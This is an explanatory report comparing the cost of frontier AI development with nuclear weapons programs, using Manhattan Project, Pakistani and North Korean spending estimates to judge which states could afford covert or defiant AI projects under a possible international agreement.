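# The cost of frontier AI projects compared with nuclear weapons programs

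## What counts as a frontier AI project and what its cost is meant to show

A frontier AI project is an effort to build an AI model about as capable as the best in existence. The term covers the model and the research, staff and computers behind it. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and spending, the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

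Nuclear weapons programs are a precedent for states paying heavily for a dangerous technology that other states wanted to deny them. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, from the United States to North Korea, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by the German broadcaster DW. Comparing the costs of these programs with those of frontier AI projects helps estimate how many states could afford to continue frontier AI work, secretly or openly, if governments agreed to restrict it.

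### How developers make a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust until the model performs well on examples. This process, called training, takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Engineers call one arithmetic operation a FLOP and measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. AI chips do many of these operations at once. Analysts express a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Developers link the chips into a cluster, a group that can work on one training run, and house it in a data center with its own power supply and cooling.

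The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes model development in stages. Staff first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, which occupies a computing cluster for weeks or months. Post-training refines the result, for example by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or programming. The final training run is the computation that produces a released model.

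Most of the effort comes before the final training run. Researchers test ideas on small models and retest the promising ones at larger scale, because many ideas that do well in small tests fail in big ones. They also use existing models to generate training data, and they train models that the company never releases. R&D compute includes all of this computing and the final training run, but not the computing used to serve users.

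*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development cost of four models, the latest of them from 2023. Research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost when company shares were counted as pay. Energy accounted for only 2–6%, though finding enough electricity in one place can still be hard.

### How a state makes a first bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. To enrich uranium, a state separates the isotope uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, usually in gas centrifuges. To get plutonium, it runs a reactor and chemically extracts the plutonium from the spent fuel. Designers must then bring a sufficient mass of the material together quickly and precisely enough for a chain reaction, in a device that fits on an aircraft or missile.

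*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, described obtaining nuclear material as the greatest single obstacle for most countries in cost, resources and risk of discovery. It put the cheapest open route to one bomb a year at about $200 million. A larger clandestine program could cost 10 to 50 times as much and still fail.

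Like bomb material in a weapons program, AI chips are the expensive input to an AI project and the one that outsiders can most easily count. But chips are sold commercially, with roughly 20 million shipped by late 2025, whereas bomb material has no open market. And while a bomb that worked in 1998 still works, a model that matched the frontier two years ago is now behind it, so a state that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying.

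### Why an agreement would depend on cost

No international agreement restricts frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a detailed draft of one. The institute is a US nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to threaten human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It would also confine any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to monitored facilities.

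The draft's case for verification rests partly on the price of AI chips. They are expensive and specialized, and frontier work takes thousands of them, so large stocks are worth tracking. Scher and Thiergart (2024) add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that successful verification requires fewer governments to take part when the world's AI computing is more concentrated. If only five states could pay for a frontier AI project, inspectors and intelligence agencies could concentrate on those five, but if fifty could, the agreement would need near-universal membership or much broader monitoring.

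The cost of a frontier AI project can indicate who could afford to build the model, but not who could do some of the research toward it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of them. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Confirming that an idea works at scale takes far more hardware, which makes it easier to detect.

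A state could break the agreement covertly or defiantly. In a covert project, the state hides the work from other states and inspectors. Scher's example is a "secret Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, and verifiers may not even suspect that it exists. In a defiant project, the state works openly, in breach of an agreement or under sanctions. Better detection does not help against a defiant project, so the draft agreement relies on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the work.

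Covert and defiant projects also have different costs. A covert project must pay for concealment, and Scher and Thiergart expect it might spread its training over many small sites. One big site is hard to hide because satellite images show its cooling equipment. For this reason, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* finds the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs, somewhat inapt. A defiant project can build at full size, but it has to obtain chips that others refuse to sell, and sanctions hurt the country's wider economy.

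### One project, several prices

Published figures for AI costs often differ because they measure different things. For example, a hypothetical country with a gross domestic product (GDP) of $500 billion buys an $8 billion cluster that stays useful for four years. Staff, electricity and upkeep cost another $1 billion a year. In the first year, the developers use the whole cluster for a final training run for three months and for experiments the other nine.

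The capital cost is the full price of building the facility and filling it with hardware, here $8 billion. The amortized cost is the part of that price assigned to one run. Three months is a sixteenth of four years, so the run's share is $500 million. Yearly spending is what the country pays out each year, here $9 billion in the first year and $1 billion in each of the next three, an average of $3 billion. The GDP share is a year's cost divided by that year's GDP.

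| Measure | Amount | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of the final training run | $0.5 billion | 0.1% |
| Average yearly spending over four years | $3 billion | 0.6% |
| Capital cost | $8 billion | 1.6% |
| Spending in the first year | $9 billion | 1.8% |

A writer could make the project look cheap by quoting the top row or forbiddingly expensive by quoting the bottom one. Cost figures for real projects differ as widely. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $800 million to acquire, but that the amortized hardware and energy for its final training run cost $40 million.

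For a state violating an agreement, the capital cost usually matters more. A company can rent chips for a few months, or buy them and earn money with them after the run, but a covert project can't easily do either.

Yearly cost figures also depend on how long the hardware is assumed to last. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026). Spread over the life of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, which includes the cost of capital, unlike the invented example. The yearly figure rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Leading chips have tended to drop out of frontier training after about four years.

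GDP share compares a project's cost with a country's total output rather than its output per person. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) argues that this is the right choice for nuclear programs because income per person indicates how developed a country is, while total output better indicates the resources its government can command. A large poor country may be able to fund a project that a small rich one cannot. The measure fits AI slightly less well because a government can pay its own builders and physicists in its own currency but has to buy foreign chips with foreign currency.

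### The nuclear precedent

Poor states have built nuclear weapons while under sanctions. *Confrontation and Retreat* (Hathaway, 2000) recounts that in 1979 President Carter found that Pakistan was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant, a finding that barred most US aid. Aid stopped again in October 1990, when President Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In May 1998 Pakistan carried out six nuclear tests, which brought further sanctions.

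North Korea got further with fewer resources. It has tested six nuclear devices since 2006 and is still expanding its production of fissile material despite repeated UN sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026). Outside experts estimate that it has roughly 50 assembled warheads. US intelligence agencies believe that Kim Jong-un sees the weapons as a guarantee of his regime's survival, which largely explains why he will pay so much for them.

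A high price does not by itself stop a government that wants nuclear weapons badly enough, but these examples include only programs that succeeded. The pressure on Pakistan was also uneven, since presidential waivers allowed American aid from 1982 to 1990 while the nuclear work continued. Iraq, by contrast, still had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War and UN inspectors ended its program, although the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that it had spent 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal program, partly on secrecy and redundant plants.

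The nuclear cases show what share of GDP a determined government has been willing to spend. Dividing the yearly cost of an AI project by that share gives the smallest economy that could fund it. At a share of 1%, the hypothetical project above, which costs $3 billion a year, needs a GDP of at least $300 billion. This method shows which states could pay for a frontier model, but not whether any of them would want one as much as North Korea wanted a bomb.

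### The steps of the estimate

The calculation runs in this order:

1. Put old and new costs on one scale, starting with the Manhattan Project.
2. Price the programs of poorer states, Pakistan and North Korea, as shares of their GDP.
3. Price the development of a frontier model, including experiments and staff.
4. Price the data centers that the work needs.
5. Count the states whose economies could carry that cost at the shares found for nuclear programs.
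6. Correct the count for secrecy and for chips that a state cannot buy legally.
7. Correct it again for falling costs, which help most in a catch-up project, one that aims only to match what others have already built.

The most common error is to compare one item on one side with a whole program on the other, such as the price of a single training run with the cost of the entire Manhattan Project, about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. This makes frontier AI look cheap. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only around $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending. Three companies are a small sample and the error bars are wide, but on these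 figures a project's total R&D compute costs some four to ten times as much as its final runs, excluding staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is close to what OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 and far below its R&D compute total.

The comparison can also go wrong by using too broad a total for AI. Investment in AI facilities and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, but Epoch AI points out that most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. Even one company's total is too broad. Press reports compiled by Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for running them for customers. A state project could avoid the expense of serving customers. Nuclear totals also differ in scope, since some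 include missiles and others cover only the fissile material. The closest match for R&D compute and research staff is the cost of producing the fissile material and designing and testing the weapon, without the missiles.

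## Converting the Manhattan Project's cost into today's terms

The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project from 1942 to the end of 1945. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, that is about $34 billion today. The same share of today's economy would be more than $250 billion, including about $122 billion for the peak year. Anyone judging whether a state can afford a similar effort has to choose between these conversions, and the choice matters far more than any error in the original accounts.

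### Where the money went

*The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, from the US think tank Brookings' 1998 audit of American nuclear spending, breaks the total down by site in 1940s dollars.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment by gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment with magnets | 478 | 25% |
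| Rest of Oak Ridge | Utilities, headquarters, smaller plants | 199 | 11% |
| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Mostly uranium, some graphite and fluorine | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Backup for the plutonium reactors | 27 | 1% |
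| Total | | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the fissile material, took 84% of the money. Raw materials and heavy water bring the total to 90%. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs and dominates most popular accounts, took 4%.

The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, argues from these figures that the project was more industrial production than scientific research. He also cites the official history, which classifies 73% of the spending as "plant" and 27% as "operations". The official historians did not define these terms, but Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and other one-time purchases. This category made up 89% of the spending at K-25, the most expensive facility.

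An average cost per bomb means little because so much of the money went into plants that could keep producing. Brookings divides the spending through August 1945 by the four bombs the project had made and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. But in April 1945 Groves, who ran the project, expected to have a plutonium bomb ready every ten days from late August (Groves 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). A few months on that schedule would have reduced the average to a fraction of the Brookings figure.

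The total also leaves out most of the cost of delivering a bomb. Brookings separately counts the $76 million, in 1996 dollars, that the Army Air Forces spent adapting 46 B-29 bombers and training their crews. Developing and building the whole B-29 fleet cost about $3 billion in wartime dollars, more than the bomb itself. An AI project has no equivalent expense, so the narrower total is better for this comparison.

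### Spending by year

The project was cheap while it was only research. In a later encyclopedia article, *The Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein puts US government spending on fission research from 1939 to 1941 at around $15 million. The Army spent that much every six days in 1944, when its spending averaged $2.5 million a day. That comes to about $915 million for the year, almost half of the project's cost.

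According to Groves, the project had cost $1,493 million by 31 March 1945. That implies roughly $580 million for 1942, 1943 and the first quarter of 1945 together, and about $400 million for the rest of 1945. Groves forecast a total of $2.8 billion by June 1946 if the war lasted that long. The war ended in August 1945, and *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009) puts the total for 1942–46 at $2.2 billion.

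Brookings names 1944 as the year of highest spending, but a note in Stine's report for the Congressional Research Service names 1946. Stine's percentages fit 1944 better. She calculates that the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, which implies that federal spending was around 40% of GDP. Federal spending was near that level in fiscal years 1944 and 1945 but had fallen to about a quarter of GDP by fiscal 1946. The Army's daily spending also supports 1944, since it came to $915 million over a year, or 0.4% of the 1944 GDP of about $224 billion.

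### Three ways to convert the cost

The most common method uses consumer prices, which are about 18 times as high in the United States as in 1944. By this measure, $1.89 billion becomes $34 billion, and the $915 million of the peak year becomes about $16 billion. These are the amounts needed today to buy the ordinary goods that the original sums would have bought in 1944.

Other price measures give different results. Brookings converted $1.89 billion to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, a multiplier of 11.4. Stine used the GDP price index to convert $2.2 billion to $22 billion in 2008 dollars, a multiplier of 10. Prices rose between 1996 and 2008, so Stine's multiplier would have been larger than Brookings's if both had used the same index. Wellerstein preferred a measure based on production workers' wages, because most of the work was construction, and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars. His later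 article gives a range of $30–50 billion. An estimate of "about $30 billion" may therefore be a wage conversion that is more than a decade old, even if the writer presents it as a simple inflation adjustment.

A GDP share replaces prices with the size of the economy. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, apply the peak-year share to the US economy of 2025 as a yardstick for a hypothetical national AI project:

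0.4% × $30.5 trillion = $122 billion

The whole project cost $1.89 billion, equal to 0.84% of US GDP in 1944. The same share of today's $30.5 trillion GDP is about $257 billion. This is more than seven times the figure adjusted for consumer prices, because the economy has grown much faster than prices. Without adjusting for inflation, US GDP is about 136 times what it was in 1944. Higher prices account for a factor of 18, and the remaining factor of about 7.5 is real growth.

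The $122 billion is the sum that would take up the same share of today's American economy as the project did of the 1944 economy, not the cost of building Oak Ridge and Hanford again. MeasuringWorth, a website on historical values, recommends GDP share for judging how important a project was to its country. Its *Choosing the Best Indicator to Measure Relative Worth* gives the example of the Empire State Building, which cost $41 million in 1931. In 2009 dollars, that is $491 million by the GDP price index but $7.6 billion by GDP share.

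The third method uses government spending. Federal outlays were about $7 trillion in fiscal 2025, and 1% of that is $70 billion. Brookings puts the cost of the war at about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars. The bomb accounted for a smaller share of that, 0.65%, which was less than the country spent on small arms and a third of what it spent on tanks.

| Yardstick | Whole project | Peak year | Question it answers |
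|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | $34 billion | $16 billion | What would the money buy today? |
| GDP | $257 billion | $122 billion | How much of the country's output did it take? |
| Federal spending | – | $70 billion | How much of the government's budget did it take? |

### Which measure suits a study of affordability

The GDP share is the most useful measure here because it allows comparison between countries of different sizes. A sum of $34 billion could be a minor item for the United States and ruinous for a small state. A share of 0.4% is the same burden relative to output whether it means $122 billion a year in the United States or $2 billion a year in a country with a GDP of $500 billion. The share also doesn't depend on a price index. In today's prices, the US economy of 1944 was about $4 trillion, roughly the size of Japan's or India's now, and $16 billion is again 0.4% of that.

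The share of government spending depends too much on circumstances. In 1944 the US had a war economy, so 1% of federal spending was 0.4% of GDP. Today it is a little over 0.2%. A government that mobilized for an AI project could also raise its total spending, and then the old percentage would be a poor guide to what it could pay.

Budget share does help show how easily officials can hide a project. Groves told the secretary of war that only seven members of Congress had learned the Manhattan Project's general purpose. A project that takes 1% of a large war budget is easier to hide from a legislature than one that costs the same in peacetime.

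Whether to use the peak year or the total depends on what the project is being compared with. This study uses yearly costs, so the matching nuclear figure is a yearly share of GDP. The peak year shows the most the American government had to spend on the project in a single year. Averaged over 1942–45, the project took only about 0.2% of GDP a year. Neither figure is a limit on what the United States could have paid, because the government spent a hundred times as much on everything else in the peak year.

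The project strained scarce supplies to a degree that no dollar figure shows. Wellerstein reports an estimate that in 1943 it used over half of the Army's construction labor and steel. About 500,000 people worked on it at some point, almost 1% of the civilian labor force. Groves could get what he needed because his project had the highest priority in the war economy. A state that has the money for an AI project but can't buy chips is in a much worse position than he was.

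### Counting AI spending in Manhattan Projects

Journalists often compare AI spending with the large government projects of the last century. For example, TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with the inflation-adjusted costs of the Manhattan Project (about $36 billion) and the Apollo moon landings ($250–300 billion). It also cites a forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

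On those figures, AI investment equals 44 Manhattan Projects. The arithmetic is correct, but other reasonable choices give very different results. The last two rows of the table below use the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

| AI spending | Manhattan Project | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Investment since 2013, $1.6 trillion | Whole project, consumer prices, $36 billion | 44 |
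| Investment since 2013, $1.6 trillion | Whole project, GDP share, $257 billion | 6 |
| Four companies in 2026, $650 billion | Whole project, consumer prices, $36 billion | 18 |
| Four companies in 2026, $650 billion | Peak year, GDP share, $122 billion | 5 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, $5 billion | Peak year, consumer prices, $16 billion | 0.3 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, $5 billion | Peak year, GDP share, $122 billion | 0.04 |

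Switching from consumer prices to GDP share cuts the headline ratio from 44 to 6. Comparing one year with one year, instead of with a whole project, matters nearly as much. The $1.6 trillion is also a worldwide total. Spread over 13 years, it is roughly 0.1% of world output a year, which is less than the average share of American output that the Manhattan Project took. The 0.1% average doesn't reflect how fast AI investment has grown, but it shows that the headline ratio is a poor measure of the burden on any one country.

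The largest distortion comes from comparing an industry with a single project. The four companies compete with one another, so a fair wartime equivalent of their combined spending would be the output of several arms manufacturers. Brookings estimates that the United States spent $64 billion in 1996 dollars on tanks alone, three times the cost of the bomb, but describing that spending as three Manhattan Projects would not be useful.

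OpenAI's spending on R&D compute is much closer to the cost of a single project, though the figure excludes staff and is two years old. In 2024, it was less than a third of the Manhattan Project's peak-year spending when adjusted for consumer prices, and about 4% when both are measured as shares of GDP. The figure of 44 would mislead someone asking whether a state could copy one frontier developer.

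Comparisons with Apollo have a similar problem of scope. Stine counts only the moon program, which took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, the same share as the Manhattan Project. Berg and Ho count all of NASA, at about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion in today's economy. Both figures are labeled Apollo, but using the larger one halves the relative size of any AI project.

### Why the first bomb cost so much

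Much of the money paid for backup methods in case others failed. By December 1942 American scientists knew several ways to obtain fissile material but had proved none of them at scale. That month they decided to build three major plants at once, for gaseous diffusion (K-25), electromagnetic separation (Y-12) and plutonium production (Hanford). Groves explained that they expected at least one method to run into insurmountable difficulties. None did, but no method became good enough for them to abandon the others safely. These three plants took 73% of the project's money. The project also built heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the reactors, and later added a small thermal diffusion plant to feed Y-12.

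A builder who already knew that plutonium would work could have run a much cheaper project by leaving out the enrichment plants, Oak Ridge's headquarters and utilities, and the heavy water. The remaining items in the Brookings table cost about $700 million, 37% of the total.

That would have been a reckless bet in 1942. Two years later, Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium would not work in the gun design, which fires one piece of material into another. The laboratory had to reorganize around implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with precisely timed explosives. The method had almost no precedent. As late as April 1945, Groves based his plans on the uranium bomb and treated the plutonium bomb as less certain.

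Haste raised the project's cost. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the builders skipped the usual pilot stage and went straight from the laboratory to full-scale production, which led to shutdowns and constant repairs. By mid-1944 spending had reached $100 million a month. At that point, according to Atomic Archive, Y-12 had operating problems and K-25 still had no suitable barrier, the porous material needed for gaseous diffusion. The major work took about three years, which Wellerstein describes as still the fastest of any nuclear weapons program.

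Groves wrote that it had not been possible to make even reasonable estimates of the project's cost in advance. Stine cites an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In late 1942 the project's scientific leaders asked President Roosevelt for $400 million. The actual cost to the end of 1945 was almost 13 times the first figure and nearly five times the second.

The first builder's cost is a poor forecast of what later builders pay. Before 1945, the risk of failure was a reason not to try. In early 1942, German Army officials judged a bomb technically feasible, but the expense, risk and time required deterred them. British scientists thought that the United States or Germany could build one but that trying would be a serious gamble for Britain. After Hiroshima, every government knew that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, and scientists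 working in the Soviet Union after the war perfected the centrifuge, which the Americans had dropped.

In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a program making one bomb a year would cost at least $200 million, roughly a hundredth of the $21.6 billion that Brookings gives for the Manhattan Project in 1996 dollars. The Manhattan Project's plants could make far more bombs than that. But even the office's estimate for a larger clandestine program, $2–10 billion, is less than half of the Manhattan Project's cost.

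The R&D compute used outside final training runs is frontier AI's counterpart to the redundant plants. A catch-up project could avoid some of it by copying what worked. The savings are harder to estimate than in the nuclear case because AI developers make thousands of small decisions rather than one large choice among enrichment methods.

Later nuclear programs also lack some of the advantages the United States had. Groves could hire DuPont to build and run Hanford and Union Carbide to run K-25, and the Tennessee Valley Authority already had the electricity for Oak Ridge. A poorer state has to create or import that industry, which can use up much of what it saves by already knowing how a bomb works. Iraq spent heavily and failed to build one, long after other countries had worked out the physics.

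## What Pakistan and North Korea spent on nuclear weapons

Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons with economies a small fraction of the size of America's in 1944. Neither has published what it spent, and outside estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. The better-supported estimates put Pakistan's spending at 0.2–0.5% of GDP a year, close to the 0.4% that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project in its peak year. North Korea may now spend around 2% a year, but the evidence is much weaker.

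Published totals often combine the cost of a first weapon, the yearly cost of an arsenal and the cost of missiles. The cost of a first weapon is the most comparable to the cost of an AI project, but arsenal costs are also useful because they show what share of GDP a poor state is willing to spend year after year.

### Pakistan's first weapon

Pakistan started its weapons program in 1972. The most concrete early cost figure is a $450 million budget request that Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto received in February 1975, according to *The Price of Nonconventional Security* (Khan 2016). The request covered uranium processing, a production complex at Dera Ghazi Khan, a centrifuge plant at Kahuta and a weapon design program, but not missiles.

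Pakistan's GDP was about $11 billion in 1975, according to World Bank data, so the $450 million request equaled 4% of one year's output. But Pakistan only began producing highly enriched uranium for weapons in the early 1980s. Spread over 1975–82, the request is about 0.3% of GDP a year. Actual spending may have been higher, since few projects of this kind stay within their first budget.

Khan converts the request to $17.2 billion in 2015 dollars by multiplying it by 38. US consumer prices rose by a factor of only about 4.4 in the 40 years to 2015, which would make the request worth about $2 billion. Several other conversions in the same paper have this problem, so its unconverted figures are safer to use.

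Estimates for the whole development period vary more. Khan cites a 2004 column by Hari Sud that put the cost at $12 billion for 1978–89, including $5 billion for hardware and $2 billion for the labor of 12,000 scientists and engineers. Sud's total is almost certainly too high. Pakistan's GDP averaged about $30 billion a year in that period, so the program would have cost more than 3% of GDP, roughly half of what the country spent on its entire military. The labor figure implies $18,500 per person per year, when GDP per person was around $350.

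An unnamed Pakistani official gave a much lower figure of $3.2 billion for nuclear weapons and missiles since the early 1970s. That is $100 million a year, or about 0.25% of GDP. The official also said the program had taken 7.8% of the defense budget for 32 years. Pakistan's defense spending was mostly 5–6% of GDP, so the program would have taken 0.4–0.5% of GDP, nearly twice the share implied by the dollar figure. The official published no data that would show which figure is right.

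General Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's ruler, claimed in 2004 that the government had spent more on the program in the previous three or four years than in the 30 years before. The physicist Mian considers this consistent with the rapid expansion of the country's plants after 2000, which he describes in *Pakistan*, a survey of its arsenal. If both Musharraf and the unnamed official were right, the program cost less than $1.6 billion up to the 1998 tests. Musharraf had an obvious reason to play up his own contribution, but even twice that total would be far below Sud's.

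### Pakistan's yearly spending

Pakistan had about 14 nuclear weapons in 2000 and around 165 in 2021. In 2001 the retired general Mahmud Ali Durrani estimated that the country spent $300–400 million a year on nuclear weapons and related programs, or 0.4–0.5% of GDP. He thought Pakistan might need to spend about 0.5% of GDP a year for at least ten years to add better missiles, early warning and a force that could survive a first strike.

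Journalists most often quote a figure of $2.2 billion for 2011, from Blair and Brown (2011), *World Spending on Nuclear Weapons Surpasses $1 Trillion Per Decade*, a study for the disarmament group Global Zero. Blair and Brown call this the full cost, which includes damage to health and the environment. They give the core cost, which covers only the weapons, missiles and command systems, as $1.8 billion in a table but $800 million in the text.

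The lower value fits the evidence better. The estimate started from a Pakistani journalist's figures for 2009, which were $300 million for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and $481 million for missiles, together about 10% of the defense budget. Missiles took 62% of the money, so the rest, which is the part of the program most like an AI project, cost only about 0.2% of GDP.

A still higher estimate, $2.5 billion a year, comes from a 2014 article by Mian and M. V. Ramana. That would be over 40% of the $6 billion they thought Pakistan spent on its military in 2012, whereas most analysts assume a nuclear share of about 10%. Khan reviewed these and other estimates and found that none clearly explained its method, components and data. Mian now writes that secrecy makes any reliable estimate impossible.

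Khan tried to do better by adding up costs that he could trace for fiscal 2014–15:

| Item | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Development spending of the atomic energy commission, the nuclear regulator and the space agency | 600 |
| Imports related to nuclear work | 172 |
| Pay for 120,000 staff | 381 |
| Total | 1,153 |

This total includes civilian nuclear power, which Khan could not separate out, and may leave out military spending hidden elsewhere. He describes it as about 1% of GDP, but Pakistan's GDP was at least $270 billion at the time, so the share was closer to 0.4%.

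*Premeditated* (2026), the latest yearly survey by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), estimates that Pakistan spent $1.5 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025. ICAN assumes that 10% of Pakistan's military spending is nuclear, citing a 2016 parliamentary report that put the share at 9.8%. That is again about 0.4% of GDP, using an International Monetary Fund estimate of roughly $410 billion. ICAN's figure rose by 18% in 2025 because military spending rose, and it would have done so even if Pakistan had cut its nuclear work that year.

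### North Korea's development costs

South Korean government analysis put North Korea's nuclear spending at $1.1–3.2 billion overall, according to a January 2016 Reuters report carried by NDTV. The $3.2 billion figure includes missiles, but the $1.1 billion figure does not. A news agency report in Gephardt Daily gives up to $1.5 billion for nuclear weapons and another $1.7 billion for missiles, which add up to $3.2 billion.

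The military reporter Yang, in *How Much Did North Korea Spend on Missiles Despite Economic Failure?*, breaks down the nuclear part:

| Item | Estimated cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear facilities | 600–700 |
| Highly enriched uranium | 200–400 |
| Weapon experiments and tests | 160–230 |
| Basic research on fusion | 100–200 |
| Total | about 1,100–1,500 |

The $600–700 million figure is the South Korean defense ministry's 2012 estimate for the Yongbyon nuclear center. According to Gephardt Daily, that estimate includes an enrichment plant, so the total may count some enrichment costs twice.

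These figures cover everything up to the third nuclear test, in 2013. North Korea's program relied on plutonium from the start, and the country did not show foreigners a centrifuge plant until November 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*. Reaching the first test, in 2006, cost less than $1 billion if enriched uranium is excluded.

*3,000 experts run NK nuclear program* (Lee, 2012) reports a far higher estimate from an anonymous nuclear expert, at least $6.58 billion. This includes $2.72 billion for operating the plutonium and uranium programs, a cost that the South Korean breakdown does not list. The expert also estimated $2.01 billion for construction and $1.34 billion for turning the material into weapons. He assumed that North Korea had no trouble getting technology and equipment, and said that buying them secretly would have cost much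 more.

Missile costs are harder to estimate because no one outside North Korea knows the price of a rocket. In 2012, South Korea's Unification Ministry estimated that two launches had cost $600 million, plus $400 million for the launch site and $300 million for other facilities, according to Zee News. But Yang cites a Russian space expert who saw the Unha-3 rocket that year and valued it and its satellite at $50–60 million. A Japanese newspaper reported that North Korea's ruling party had told its members that a launch cost $30 million. The highest of these estimates, $300 million per launch, is ten times the lowest, though the launches were similar.

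### How ICAN arrives at $656 million a year

ICAN estimates that North Korea spent $656 million on nuclear weapons in 2025. It multiplies three numbers:

44.4 trillion South Korean won × 35% × 6% = 932 billion won, or $656 million

The first number is the South Korean central bank's estimate of North Korea's gross national income in 2024, about $31.2 billion at ICAN's exchange rate. The 35% is the assumed share of income that goes to the military, and the 6% is the assumed share of military spending that goes to nuclear weapons. ICAN's text gives the intermediate result for military spending as 1.55 trillion won instead of 15.5 trillion, but the final figure is correct.

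Each input has plausible alternatives. The United Nations estimates North Korea's 2024 GDP at only $17.2 billion, according to The Moscow Times (2026). South Korea's central bank has since put North Korea's 2025 national income at $33.8 billion, The Korea Times (2026) reports.

Estimates of the military's share of GDP vary more. A US State Department report gave 13.4–23.3% for 2007–17, depending on how it converted the currency, according to Kazinform's *N. Korea ranks №1 in military spending as percentage of GDP*. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's range was 20–30%, according to Overt Defense's *New Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) Report Assesses North Korean Capabilities* (2021). The lowest figure is the official defense budget, about $1.47 billion for 2023, according to Grevatt and MacDonald's *North Korea set for modest increase in defence spending*.

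ICAN's figures for the nuclear share in other countries include 3% for India and 10% for Pakistan. The table shows the results of changing each input separately, then all three together.

| Input changed | New value | Yearly nuclear spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $656 million |
| National income | $17.2 billion | $361 million |
| National income | $33.8 billion | $710 million |
| Military spending | $1.47 billion (official budget) | $88 million |
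| Military share | 13.4% | $251 million |
| Military share | 30% | $562 million |
| Nuclear share | 3% | $328 million |
| Nuclear share | 10% | $1,093 million |
| All three low | $17.2 billion, 13.4%, 3% | $69 million |
| All three high | $33.8 billion, 35%, 10% | $1,183 million |

Even excluding the official budget, which almost no outside analyst accepts, the highest estimate is 17 times the lowest. As a share of national income, the estimates range from 0.4% to 3.5%.

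The two percentages are also less independent than they look. The 35% comes from a South Korean defense institute's estimate that North Korea spent $8.77 billion on its military in 2009, when its national income was $25 billion. The 6% comes from Blair and Brown, who divided an estimated $500 million of nuclear spending by military spending of $8.8 billion. Multiplying the percentages therefore cancels the military figure:

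($8.8 billion ÷ $25 billion) × ($0.5 billion ÷ $8.8 billion) = 2%

ICAN's estimate is essentially Blair and Brown's $500 million, scaled up for the growth of North Korea's income. Blair and Brown cite no source for the $500 million and warn of wide margins of error. ICAN also assumes that North Korea spends 2.1% of its national income on nuclear weapons every year, so dividing ICAN's dollar figure by GDP to find the burden on the economy just gives back that assumption.

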